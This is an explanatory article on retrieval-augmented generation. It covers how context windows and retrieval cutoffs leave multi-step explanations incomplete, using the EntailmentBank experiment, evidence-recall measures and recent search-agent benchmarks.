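# Retrieval before reasoning: how a limited context window leaves multi-step outputs incomplete, and what multi-round retrieval changes

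## How a language model reads a corpus larger than its window

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text before it. Some of the information it uses is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. The rest must be in its input, which is usually the only source for recent events, private files or obscure details. The input has a maximum size. When the facts are in a corpus (a collection of sentences or documents) that exceeds this size, other software must select a small part of the corpus before the model reads any of it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It suits questions that a single passage can answer, but questions that need several linked facts are harder because the software selects the text before the model does the reasoning that would show which facts matter.

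### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of long words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. It has to hold the reply as well as the input, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, along with any tokens the model uses to reason before it answers.

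The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens and replies of up to 128,000 for a model released on 1 September 2026, which Fable 5.2 has since followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, repeats those numbers for the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to 1 million tokens of input, and a Free Press Journal news report, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026), gives the same size for the newer Gemini 4 Neon.

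The size of the window can also depend on where a customer uses the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 1 million tokens on Anthropic's programming interface and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 500,000 for the same model in paid chat.

A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's ratio of tokens to words, or several long novels. English Wikipedia is thousands of times longer, and the web is far larger still.

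### From query to output

An invented question will serve for the rest of this section: which river supplies the town that produced the Marrow Street clock? Suppose that a corpus of a million sentences contains these three:

- Ilse Tarn built the Marrow Street clock.
- Ilse Tarn never worked outside Velby.
- The river Skarn supplies Velby with drinking water.

In the basic pipeline, a retriever takes the question as its query, scores the items in the corpus against it, and returns only the k items with the highest scores. The number k is called the cutoff. Software then pastes those items into a prompt with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its output from that prompt.

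In *SoK*, a survey of such systems, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe a retriever that takes a query *q* and fetches a set *D* of the top-k documents from a corpus *C*. The model then produces an output *y* conditioned only on *q* and *D*. A fact that appears only in a document ranked just below the cutoff cannot affect the output unless the model remembers it from training. This is single-round retrieval, because retrieval runs once, from the original question and before any reasoning. The model cannot stop partway through its answer to request a missing item, and Mishra and colleagues trace some invented facts in model outputs to that restriction.

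The window limits k. With a window of 1,000 tokens, 300 of them reserved for instructions and the reply, and sentences averaging 20 tokens, the prompt has room for 35 sentences. Early experiments worked at about this scale; the one in the next section passed 25 sentences to the model. A million-token window would hold tens of thousands of such sentences, so designers today usually set k well below the limit, partly because of cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. At those prices, a prompt that fills the input allowance costs about $18 for input alone. A later section considers whether a much higher cutoff would solve the problem.

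### How retrievers score

The oldest scoring method still in wide use counts matching words. Its standard form is BM25, which gives an item *d* the following score for a query *q*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word occurs in the item, and IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the corpus, so "Marrow" counts for much more than "town". The fraction levels off as *f(t,d)* grows, so a tenth occurrence of a word adds little to the score. |*d*| is the item's length and *L* is the average length; dividing by *L* keeps long items from ranking higher just for containing more words. The constants *k*₁ and *b* tune these two effects, and *k*₁ is unrelated to the cutoff k.

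On the invented question, BM25 scores the first sentence highly because it contains "Marrow", "Street" and "clock". The Skarn sentence earns some points for "river" and "supplies", but the corresponding sentence for every other town in the corpus scores about the same. "Ilse Tarn never worked outside Velby" shares no word with the question, so it scores zero.

Dense retrieval is designed to match meaning instead of spelling. A neural network, the encoder, turns each item into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding, and does the same with the query. An item's score is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results.

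$$s(q,d)=\sum_i E(q)_i\,E(d)_i$$

With lists of only two numbers, a query at (2, 1) scores 6 against an item at (3, 0) and 4 against an item at (0, 4), so the first item ranks higher. Developers train the encoder on pairs of questions and relevant passages until such pairs get high products. The system can embed the whole corpus in advance, so at query time it only has to embed the query and find the largest products. A dense retriever can connect "supplies" with "provides water to", which BM25 cannot. But each item has to fit into one fixed list of numbers, computed before the question is known, and that list can lose the details that distinguish rare names.

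A reranker is a model that takes the query and one item together and returns a single score for the pair. This allows a closer comparison, because the model can weigh each word of the item against each word of the query. Running it on a million sentences for every query would be far too slow, so BM25 or a dense retriever first selects a shortlist of perhaps a hundred items, which the reranker reorders before the cutoff. It can move an item from rank 80 to rank 3, but it cannot recover an item missing from the shortlist.

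### Why a chain needs all its links

Unlike the river question, "Who built the Marrow Street clock?" is a plain lookup. One sentence answers it, and that sentence shares the question's rarest words, so any decent retriever will rank it at or near the top. A reader who has that sentence needs none of the other 999,999.

The river question requires two steps. The first two sentences imply that the clock came from Velby. Combining that intermediate conclusion with the third sentence gives the answer, the Skarn. Each sentence is a premise, a single piece of evidence used in a step of reasoning, and the argument needs all three. Without the sentence about where Tarn worked, for example, the model can't connect the clockmaker to any of the rivers.

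That sentence is also the hardest to find. It is linked to the question through the name Ilse Tarn, which is not in the question and which a reader learns only from the first premise. Even a reranker that compared the sentence directly with the question would be unlikely to score it highly. Researchers call each such link a hop, meaning that finding the next fact depends on having found the previous one. Mishra and colleagues conclude that retrieval in a single pass "cannot resolve" this dependency. That is too strong as a universal claim, because a generous cutoff may include the missing sentence by luck, and some corpora contain one sentence that states the whole connection. But the difficulty does not come from poor scoring, since a retriever could score every sentence sensibly against the words of the question and still rank this one 50,000th.

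### Where text drops out

The cutoff is the most obvious place to lose a premise. The sentence that states it stays in the corpus, and a different query, such as one that mentions Ilse Tarn, could still retrieve it.

Even when the retriever returns an item, part of its text may never reach the window. Many encoders read only the first few hundred tokens of a document, so later paragraphs don't affect its score, and the software that builds the prompt often limits length too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's file of notes from earlier sessions, whichever comes first. If the fact about Velby were on line 300 of such a file, it would be left out. Designers reduce this loss by cutting long documents into short passages and indexing each one separately, but this can separate a statement from the context needed to understand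 it. A passage that reads "she never worked outside Velby" is of little use if the sentence naming Ilse Tarn is in another passage.

Judging by an earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, early Claude models silently cut off the excess from an over-long prompt. That version describes a switch to an error message, starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since the Claude 4.5 generation, the interface has accepted a request whose input and maximum reply length together exceed the window. If the model then runs out of room, it stops before finishing the answer, and the interface reports the reason.

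The remaining place where information can be lost matters only in long runs. A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Each search adds text to its window, as does its own reasoning. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes how this material accumulates until the agent either reaches the limit or spends tokens on text that no longer helps. The harness, the software that runs the searches and controls what enters the window, then has to make room. Anthropic documents several ways to do this. A chat interface can drop the oldest text first. A harness can delete old search results while keeping the rest of the conversation, or it can have a model replace the earlier part of the run with a summary, which is called compaction.

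An agent might find the sentence about Tarn and the clock in its first search and the sentence about the Skarn in its fortieth. By then, the harness may have deleted the results of the first search. A summary might keep "the clock came from Velby" but omit how the agent knew. The agent could then still name the right river, but the window would no longer contain the premises it needs to show why.

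### Measuring what is missing

To measure such losses, researchers need to know what a system should have found. Human annotators therefore mark the items needed to answer each question, called its gold evidence. For the river question, the gold evidence is the three sentences about Tarn, Velby and the Skarn.

Evidence recall is the share of the gold evidence that the retriever returned. If *G* is the set of gold items and *D* the set of retrieved ones, then

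$$\text{evidence recall}=\frac{|G\cap D|}{|G|}$$

A retriever that returns the clock sentence and the Skarn sentence but misses the one between them scores two thirds. Full-set recall is stricter because it is the share of questions for which the retriever returned every gold item. The river question therefore counts as a failure, just as it would if all three sentences were missing.

Evidence recall and full-set recall can differ widely. If ten questions have three gold sentences each and a retriever finds 20 of the 30, its evidence recall is 67 percent. Its full-set recall is zero if it missed one sentence for every question, but 60 percent if the ten misses fell on only four questions, because the other six then have all their evidence. The two measures are the same for questions that need only one fact, which is one reason a retriever that does well on simple questions can do poorly on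 multi-step ones.

Both measures are based on what the retriever returned, so they count losses at the cutoff but may miss the others. If the annotators marked whole documents, a document whose end was cut off still counts as found. A search result also counts as found even if the harness deleted it before the agent wrote its answer. The measures can also count information as missing when the retriever returned it in a second sentence that the annotators did not mark.

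An output is complete if it contains every premise and every step needed to reach its conclusion. Full-set recall does not guarantee completeness, since a model with all three sentences in its window may still write only that Tarn built the clock and that the answer is therefore the Skarn. Full-set recall is not strictly necessary either. A model that had learned during training where Tarn worked could supply that premise itself, although a reader would then have no retrieved sentence to check it against. A correct answer is even weaker evidence of completeness, because if the Skarn happened to be the only river in the retrieved sentences, a model could name it without having established anything about Velby and the clock.

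## The EntailmentBank experiment: explaining answers from 25 retrieved sentences

A correct answer is weak evidence of completeness, so a test of completeness has to score the explanation. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) built such a test, EntailmentBank, in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. They gave a language model a school science question and its correct answer, and scored only the argument it wrote to connect known facts to that answer. In the hardest version, the facts were in a corpus more than 400 times the size of the model's context window.

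### Building the trees

An entailment tree explains a statement, called the hypothesis, by combining premises into intermediate conclusions and finally into the hypothesis itself. The premises are the leaves of the tree and the hypothesis is its root. For the river question, the hypothesis would be that the Skarn supplies the town that produced the Marrow Street clock. The tree would have two steps and five nodes: the three sentences as leaves, the intermediate conclusion about Velby, and the root.

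EntailmentBank contains 1,840 trees for questions from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, wrote the trees in about 600 paid hours. They were asked to put a single inference in each step and to include all the knowledge a young child would need. The trees therefore contain facts most adults would skip, such as that a mirror is a kind of reflective object. They average 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. Half have one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

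Most of the corpus comes from WorldTree, a set of tables of elementary science knowledge whose rows read as English sentences. The annotators added facts when they found no suitable ones. A follow-up study, *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022), reports a total of about 11,000 entries.

Annotators started with a ranked pool of possibly relevant facts for each question, supplied by two classifiers. One of these, built on the language model RoBERTa, also served as the retriever in the experiment. This probably made retrieval look somewhat better than it would in a fresh corpus, since annotators were more likely to use sentences that the retriever already ranked highly.

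A language model produces text, so Dalvi and colleagues needed a way to write a tree as a line of text. Every input sentence gets a label (sent1, sent2 and so on), intermediate conclusions get the labels int1, int2 and so on, and "hypot" stands for the hypothesis. With the three river sentences as input, the tree would be:

`sent1 & sent2 -> int1: the clock came from Velby ; sent3 & int1 -> hypot`

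The model writes intermediate conclusions in its own words, but it can refer to a premise only by its label. A sentence that the retriever missed has no label, so it cannot be a leaf of the tree. The model then has to leave the premise out, replace it with another sentence, or write an intermediate conclusion that its premises don't support.

### Three tasks

The researchers defined three tasks, which differ in the sentences that the system receives along with the question, answer and hypothesis:

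- In the gold-only task, the input contains the premises of the annotators' tree and nothing else.
- In the distractor task, it contains those premises mixed with irrelevant sentences, 30 sentences in all.
- In the full-corpus task, the system has the whole corpus and must find the premises itself.

The researchers used the largest version of T5, a Google language model, which has 11 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,313 of the questions, named the resulting models EntailmentWriters, and tested them on 340 other questions.

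T5's input was limited to 512 tokens, enough for roughly 25 sentences. For the full-corpus task, the researchers therefore added a single round of retrieval that kept 25 sentences, about 0.2 percent of the corpus. The query contained the answer as well as the question, an advantage that a system answering a new question would not have. In the clock example, the query would have included the word "Skarn" from the start, but that would not have helped to find the sentence about Tarn's workplace.

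Comparing the distractor and full-corpus tasks is useful because Dalvi and colleagues used the same trained model for both and gave it a similar number of sentences in each. The main difference is that only the distractor task guarantees that those sentences include every premise.

### Scores

The researchers compared each of the model's trees with the annotators' tree, called the gold tree, in four ways. The first is leaf F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of the model tree's leaves that are also in the gold tree, and recall *R* is the share of the gold tree's leaves that are also in the model's tree.

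$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model explains the river answer using only the clock sentence and the Skarn sentence, its precision is 1 because both are gold leaves. Its recall is two thirds because it used two of the three gold leaves. F1 is therefore 0.8, or 80 on the researchers' 0-to-100 scale. Unlike evidence recall, leaf F1 depends on which sentences the model uses as well as which ones the retriever finds.

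Step F1 applies the same formula to steps, and a step counts as correct only if its inputs are exactly those of the corresponding gold step. Software matches each of the model's conclusions to the gold conclusion whose underlying leaves overlap most with its own. Intermediate F1 evaluates the wording of the intermediate conclusions using BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A conclusion counts as correct if it scores above 0.28 when compared with its gold counterpart. A tree is fully correct if it has no errors in its leaves, steps or intermediate conclusions.

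| Task | Leaf F1 | Trees with all leaves correct | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Fully correct trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-only | 99.0 | 89.4% | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| Distractor | 89.1 | 48.8% | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Full-corpus | 39.9 | 3.8% | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

These percentages come to 120 fully correct trees out of 340 test questions in the gold-only task, 87 in the distractor task and 10 in the full-corpus task. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the number of correct trees by about a quarter, and making the model depend on retrieval reduced the remaining number by almost nine tenths.

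The retriever found 66.1 percent of the needed sentences on average, so about a third never reached the context window. These missing sentences explain only part of the drop in leaf F1. A model that received 66.1 percent of the gold leaves and selected exactly those would have a precision of 100 percent and a leaf F1 of about 80, which is about twice what EntailmentWriter scored.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from reusing the distractor model without further training, since it had been trained only on inputs that contained a full set of premises. Another part comes from facts about the situation in the question, such as that a ball rolls down a hill. The annotators sometimes used these facts as leaves, but they were not in the corpus. A system could have derived them from the question, but this one did not, so it could not reproduce some gold trees even with perfect retrieval.

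For each question, Dalvi and colleagues also removed from the corpus the few sentences that closely resembled a gold premise, so that a system could not lose marks for building a different valid tree. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also makes retrieval harder than in an ordinary corpus, where a retriever that misses one statement of a fact may find another.

Long trees were a problem even with every premise in the window. The researchers broke down the distractor results by the number of steps in the gold tree:

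| Steps in gold tree | Questions | Trees with all leaves correct | Fully correct trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87.4% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 32.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 31.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 28 | 32.1% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 51 | 5.9% | 0% |

Of the 87 fully correct trees, 69 had a single step. The model got only 18 of the 253 longer trees right, and none with more than four steps. So retrieval doesn't explain all of the 97 percent of trees that failed in the full-corpus task, since most of the multi-step ones would have failed this strict test anyway.

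### Valid trees that scored as wrong

The automatic test was probably too strict. When people rated a random sample of 50 trees from the gold-only task, they accepted 58 percent, while the automatic score for that task was about 35 percent. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

The disagreement usually arose because the same premises can be combined in more than one way to support a conclusion. If the gold tree combines three sentences in one step and the model combines two before adding the third, the model's tree may be valid and still have a step F1 of zero. This happened with a question about a chocolate bar left in the sun, where the answer was that melting changes its shape. The model used exactly the annotators' leaves but grouped them differently.

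This correction makes little difference to the full-corpus result. Regrouping can help only trees with the right leaves, and only 13 of the 340 full-corpus trees (3.8 percent) had them. Some of the others may have reached the hypothesis validly from different sentences, but the number is unknown because Dalvi and colleagues reported human ratings only for the gold-only task.

### What went wrong inside the trees

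The researchers also read 50 imperfect trees from the development set, a separate group of 187 questions used to choose between versions of the model. About half had incorrect or missing leaves. Roughly a quarter were valid trees that the scoring rejected. In about a fifth, the model chose the right leaves but combined them badly. For example, on a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, it concluded that a person outside could see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. The few remaining trees had conclusions that no later step used or stated the hypothesis too early.

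The paper's example of a missing leaf comes from a question about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, to which the answer is that it helps them find food. The explanation depends on the premise that mosquitoes eat animal blood, which makes animals a source of food for them. Given a further link between animals and carbon dioxide, such as that animals breathe it out, following the gas can lead mosquitoes to food. The model's tree did not use the sentence about blood, so it had no basis for calling animals food or for explaining why moving towards carbon dioxide helps mosquitoes find it.

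The model almost certainly had the blood sentence and failed to use it, since Dalvi and colleagues call it an "input fact". They don't name the task behind the 50 trees, but their development scores narrow it down. In the gold-only task, 57.2 percent of trees were imperfect and 9.1 percent had wrong leaves, so wrong leaves affected about 16 percent of the imperfect trees. The same calculation gives 69 percent for the distractor task and 99 percent for the full-corpus task. The finding of about half fits the distractor task best, perhaps with some gold-only trees mixed in, and it does not measure how often retrieval caused the damage. The mosquito tree still illustrates the damage from a missing premise, because the argument breaks at the same place whether the retriever or the model drops the sentence.

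The researchers also examined 100 individual steps from imperfect trees, again without naming the task. Thirty were correct and 13 were nearly correct, so a failed tree often contained sound steps. Among the faulty steps, 41 percent only repeated one of their premises. Another 47 percent reached a conclusion that did not follow from their listed premises, because the model had drawn on information from elsewhere in its context window.

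### Proposed remedies and later scores

Dalvi and colleagues named three remedies for the sentences that retrieval missed. The first was a better retriever. The second was to have the model read the entire corpus, which T5 could not do. At about 20 tokens per sentence, the corpus comes to some 220,000 tokens, so it would fit into the million-token context windows of 2026. The third was to let the model generate supporting sentences and then look for matching ones in the corpus.

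To address faulty reasoning, they separately suggested generating the tree one step at a time instead of all at once. They expected a single step to be easier, and hoped that checking each one would catch invalid conclusions. They did not suggest searching the corpus again between steps, but the 2022 follow-up study combined the two ideas. *Entailer* (2022) used EntailmentBank to train a model for single steps of inference.

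Step-by-step systems improved the full-corpus score. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) collects results for models built on T5-large, a smaller version of T5, still with 25 retrieved sentences. The original all-at-once method gets 2.4 percent of trees fully correct, and METGEN, a step-by-step system from 2022, gets 8.6 percent. The system in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023), which explores many possible steps before choosing one, gets 11.9 percent.

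Chen and colleagues first trained their own system on single steps from the gold trees, and it scored 9.1 percent. They then raised the score to 12.9 percent with reinforcement learning, rewarding steps that matched the gold tree and penalising wrong steps more heavily than unnecessary ones.

In the full-corpus task, Chen and colleagues' system chose all the right leaves for 13.8 percent of questions, and nearly all of those trees were fully correct. In the gold-only task, where the system always had the right leaves, only 40.6 percent of its trees were fully correct. The most likely explanation is that, in the full-corpus task, the system retrieved and selected all the right leaves mostly for easy questions with short trees.

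Replacing T5 with a far larger model made less difference than one might expect. Chen and colleagues also tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with three prompting styles, and it got 10.5 to 11.0 percent of the full-corpus trees right. Missing premises may be part of the reason, but GPT-4 also wasn't trained on the gold trees, so it had less chance to learn how the annotators tended to divide up an argument.

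Tests that supply the sentences point to the same two difficulties. In *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 three worked examples and left out the single-step questions. Their best method scored 35.5 on leaf F1. On trees that form a simple chain, its score fell from 35.7 at a depth of three to 13.5 at a depth of five. The low scores at every depth may partly reflect the annotators' conventions, but the decline suggests that longer arguments are harder for GPT-4 too. To get around these conventions, *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge each step on its merits for the 340 test questions, instead of requiring a match with one gold tree.

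Other systems may have passed 12.9 percent since. *FRVA* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the best results so far on EntailmentBank for choosing facts and for tree structure. *Empowering Tree-structured Entailment Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2024) let the retriever take earlier reasoning into account, and *InteGround* (2025) used the dataset to test verification and search planning. But there appears to be no published full-corpus score for any model newer than that 2023 version of GPT-4.

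## Why missing evidence limits how complete the reasoning can be

EntailmentWriter built 10 fully correct trees out of 340 in the full-corpus task. A better reasoner would have built more, but no reasoner could have built all 340 from the same retrieved sentences. For most questions, the retriever had left out at least one premise of the annotators' tree, a limit that full-set recall measures.

### The argument

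An explanation is grounded if every premise it relies on is a retrieved sentence that a reader can check. For a given question, let *G* be the set of needed premises, *D* the set of retrieved sentences and *L* the set of premises that the explanation cites. The argument makes two assumptions:

- A complete grounded explanation cites every needed premise, so $G\subseteq L$.
- A model can cite only sentences in its window, so $L\subseteq D$.

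It follows that $G\subseteq D$, which means that the retriever returned every needed premise. Any question with a complete grounded explanation therefore also counts towards full-set recall, and so

$$\text{share of complete grounded explanations}\;\le\;\text{full-set recall}.$$

Evidence recall limits even partial credit, because an explanation can't cite a larger share of the gold premises than the retriever found, however well the model reasons.

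### How low the cap was

Dalvi and colleagues reported the evidence recall of their EntailmentWriter retriever but not its full-set recall. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* reports both measures for that retriever and two others. Each retriever ran once per question and returned 25 sentences.

| Retriever | Evidence recall | Full-set recall | Questions with every premise |
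|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45.01% | 22.35% | 76 of 340 |
| EntailmentWriter's retriever | 59.76% | 34.70% | 118 of 340 |
| Dense retriever trained on EntailmentBank | 64.41% | 40.29% | 137 of 340 |

With EntailmentWriter's retriever, then, the model could not give complete reasoning for 222 of the 340 questions, because the retrieved facts did not include all the required ones. *METGEN* (2022), which describes one of the step-by-step systems mentioned earlier, reports a similar rate of 68 percent.

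The evidence recall of 59.76 percent is lower than the 66.1 percent that Dalvi and colleagues reported for their own retriever. The later study describes a version with a reranking step, so the two setups may have differed. If the original retriever was better, its cap was probably somewhat above 34.7 percent.

### Why multiplying probabilities gives too low a figure

A common shortcut estimates full-set recall from evidence recall. If a retriever finds each premise with probability *r*, and each find is independent of the others, it finds all *n* premises with probability

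$$P(\text{all } n \text{ found})=r^n.$$

The average EntailmentBank tree has about 4.4 leaves (its 7.6 nodes minus one conclusion for each of its 3.2 steps). With *r* = 0.598, the formula gives 0.598^4.4, or about 10 percent. The measured figure was 34.7 percent, more than three times as high.

Part of the gap comes from applying the formula to a tree of average size. As *n* grows, *r*^*n* drops steeply and then flattens out, so short trees raise the average by more than long trees lower it. If each tree has one more leaf than it has steps, the formula gives 36 percent for a one-step tree, 13 percent for a three-step tree and under 3 percent for a six-step tree. Weighting these results by the number of test questions of each size gives about 18 percent. This estimate is slightly too high because 26 percent of the test trees have at least one step with more than two premises, so they have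 more leaves than it assumes.

The rest of the gap arises because the retriever doesn't find each premise independently. Suppose it finds 90 percent of the premises for the easier half of the questions and 30 percent for the harder half, an average of 60 percent. If every question has three premises and the retriever found each one independently at that average rate, it would find all three for 22 percent of questions. But it finds all three for 73 percent of the easier questions and 3 percent of the harder ones, or 38 percent overall.

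The measured figures show that misses cluster on some questions. Overall evidence recall was 59.76 percent, including the questions where the retriever found everything. Recall on the other questions must therefore have averaged about 38 percent. If misses were independent, that average would have been about 51 percent.

Many of the misses probably occur in long trees. In the 2022 study, the premises that an improved version of the study's own retriever missed on the development questions were on average 3.0 steps away from the hypothesis in the gold tree, compared with 2.3 for those it found. The premises it found also shared 28.5 percent more single words and 68.6 percent more two-word sequences with the hypothesis than the missed ones did. Only long trees have premises far from the hypothesis, and those premises share the least wording with it for a retriever to match.

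The formula still gives a rough idea of how quickly small losses add up. If a retriever has a 90 percent chance of finding each premise, independent of the others, it will find all the premises 66 percent of the time for a question that needs four and 43 percent of the time for one that needs eight. To find all eight 90 percent of the time, it would need to find each one nearly 99 percent of the time. Newer datasets show the same gap between finding one item and finding them all. In *DocHop-QA* (2025), whose questions need evidence from several documents, one dense retriever returned the complete evidence in its top five results for only 39 percent of questions, although its recall of individual snippets was relatively high.

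### Losses below the cap

Missing evidence explains only part of the failure in the full-corpus task. The retriever found every premise for about 118 questions, but the model built 10 correct trees.

The distractor task gives a rough idea of how many to expect, because its input always contained every premise. EntailmentWriter got 25.6 percent of those trees right. Multiplying the two rates gives

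$$0.347\times 0.256\approx 0.089,$$

or about 30 trees. The observed 2.9 percent is a third of that.

This product is only a rough estimate. The retrieval rate comes from the 2022 study and the success rate from Dalvi and colleagues, who may have used a slightly different retriever. The calculation also assumes that the model handles the retriever's irrelevant sentences as well as those in the distractor task, and that questions with complete evidence are as hard as the rest. The last assumption is almost certainly wrong, because short trees are more likely to have all their premises retrieved, and the model got 79 percent of one-step trees right. We should therefore expect more than 30 correct trees, which makes the shortfall larger.

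The shortfall also appears when all the figures come from one paper. In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, the model got 21.8 percent of trees right when it received all the premises mixed with distractors. For the trained dense retriever in the table, multiplying 40.29 percent by 21.8 percent gives 8.8 percent, but the observed score was 3.2 percent.

A variant of that retriever, which added sentences it had already found to its query, came much closer to the product. Its full-set recall was 44.70 percent, which gives a product of 9.7 percent, and the system scored 8.2 percent. Based on the products, the better retriever should have added about one percentage point, but it added five. Full-set recall evidently doesn't measure everything a retriever contributes. The other sentences in the window may matter too, since a model can more easily pick out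 the right premises when the wrong ones don't resemble them.

Search agents also often fail to use evidence they have retrieved. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that when four models retrieved a document that supported the answer, they used it in their reasoning or final answer within three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time.

### When the model already knows the fact

The assumption that a model can cite only what is in its context window holds in EntailmentBank because every leaf of an entailment tree needs the label of an input sentence. It doesn't hold for ordinary prose, where a model can state a fact from memory.

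Current models can answer many difficult research questions from memory. BrowseComp is a set of difficult web research questions from OpenAI, and BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 of them with a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 46.1 percent of those 830 without search. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, six other models averaged 26.1 percent without search, with a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

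The share of correct answers can therefore exceed full-set recall when models answer from memory, but the share of grounded explanations can't, because these by definition rest on retrieved sentences. The next section covers what happens when models supply missing premises themselves.

Memory also helps search agents less than these scores suggest. *LiveBrowseComp* tested the same six models with a search tool over the BrowseComp-Plus corpus after removing every document that supported an answer. Their average score fell from 26.1 percent without search to 6.2 percent with it, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5 to 8.0 percent. The agents could often have answered correctly from memory, but after a failed search they gave a wrong answer or none.

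*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. On 366 questions, agents that retrieved gold evidence answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that did not. Better agents are more likely to find the evidence, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. But when the researchers controlled for evidence recall, 56 to 60 percent of the stronger agents' advantage over a weaker model disappeared. On questions like these, missing evidence limits short answers almost as much as it limits explanations.

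Models can answer almost no questions about obscure recent facts from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on little-reported facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and every model scored below 2 percent on them without search. The same should be true of questions about private documents that a model has never seen.

### When other sentences will do

The other assumption is that only the gold premises can support the conclusion. This is nearly true of EntailmentBank, because Dalvi and colleagues removed close matches to the gold premises from the corpus, but not of most other corpora. For example, a sentence saying that a workshop in Velby made the Marrow Street clock could replace both sentences about Ilse Tarn.

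This objection requires only a small change to the argument. A set of sentences is sufficient if it supports every step to the conclusion, and the cap becomes the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one sufficient set. This share can be much higher than full-set recall as researchers usually measure it, because annotators rarely find every sufficient set.

The difference is greatest in a very large corpus. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues searched for evidence for the BrowseComp-Plus questions in ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that Nvidia released for training language models. An AI agent split each question into the facts it depended on and searched for documents stating each one. The researchers kept a question only if they could find support for every fact, which left 57 of the 830. They marked every document they had found that supported any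 of those facts as relevant. For 43 of the 57 questions, this came to between 50 and 300 documents. Most were separate pages that stated the same facts, rather than copies of one another.

In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on these questions. With their harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 68.4 percent correctly but retrieved only 20.4 percent of the relevant documents. They attribute the gap to repetition among the documents, since an agent can learn a fact from one and ignore the other fifty that state it.

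Memory could also explain it. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 70.2 percent of the same 57 questions without searching at all, which is more than GPT-5.4 managed with search. If GPT-5.4 remembers about as much, its score shows little about what it found. Models that remember less make a better test:

| Model | Correct with search | Relevant documents retrieved | Correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 of 57 | 21.4% | 40 of 57 |
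| GPT-5.4 | 39 of 57 | 20.4% | – |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 26 of 57 | 11.5% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 of 57 | 2.8% | 1 of 57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7 of 57 | 2.6% | 0 of 57 |

Vuong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and the Tongyi model, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested the other three with BM25, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But Qwen went from no correct answers to seven after seeing less than 3 percent of the relevant documents, which memory can't explain. The Tongyi model answered only 4.6 percent of all 830 questions without tools, so most of its 26 correct answers here probably came from search too. Repeated searching therefore explains part of the results, although its share of GPT-5.4's score is unknown.

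### Counting facts instead of documents

These results are consistent with the cap, because evidence recall, the share of relevant documents retrieved, is the wrong quantity to compare with accuracy. Suppose a question needs three facts, and a corpus has 1 document for the first, 30 for the second and 69 for the third. An agent that retrieves one document for each fact has everything it needs, though its evidence recall is 3 percent. If it instead retrieves every document except the one for the first fact, its recall is 99 percent, but it can't complete the argument.

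In ClimbMix, some facts have far more supporting documents than others. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues counted 347 facts across the 57 questions. Forty of these facts had at most two supporting documents, while about a quarter had more than 40. They conclude that document recall mostly reflects how well an agent covers the most repeated facts, and they recommend measuring coverage fact by fact.

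In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), agents were more accurate when they had found a larger share of the facts they needed, and finding too few was the most consistent predictor of failure. Most models did much better when the researchers gave them all the facts directly.

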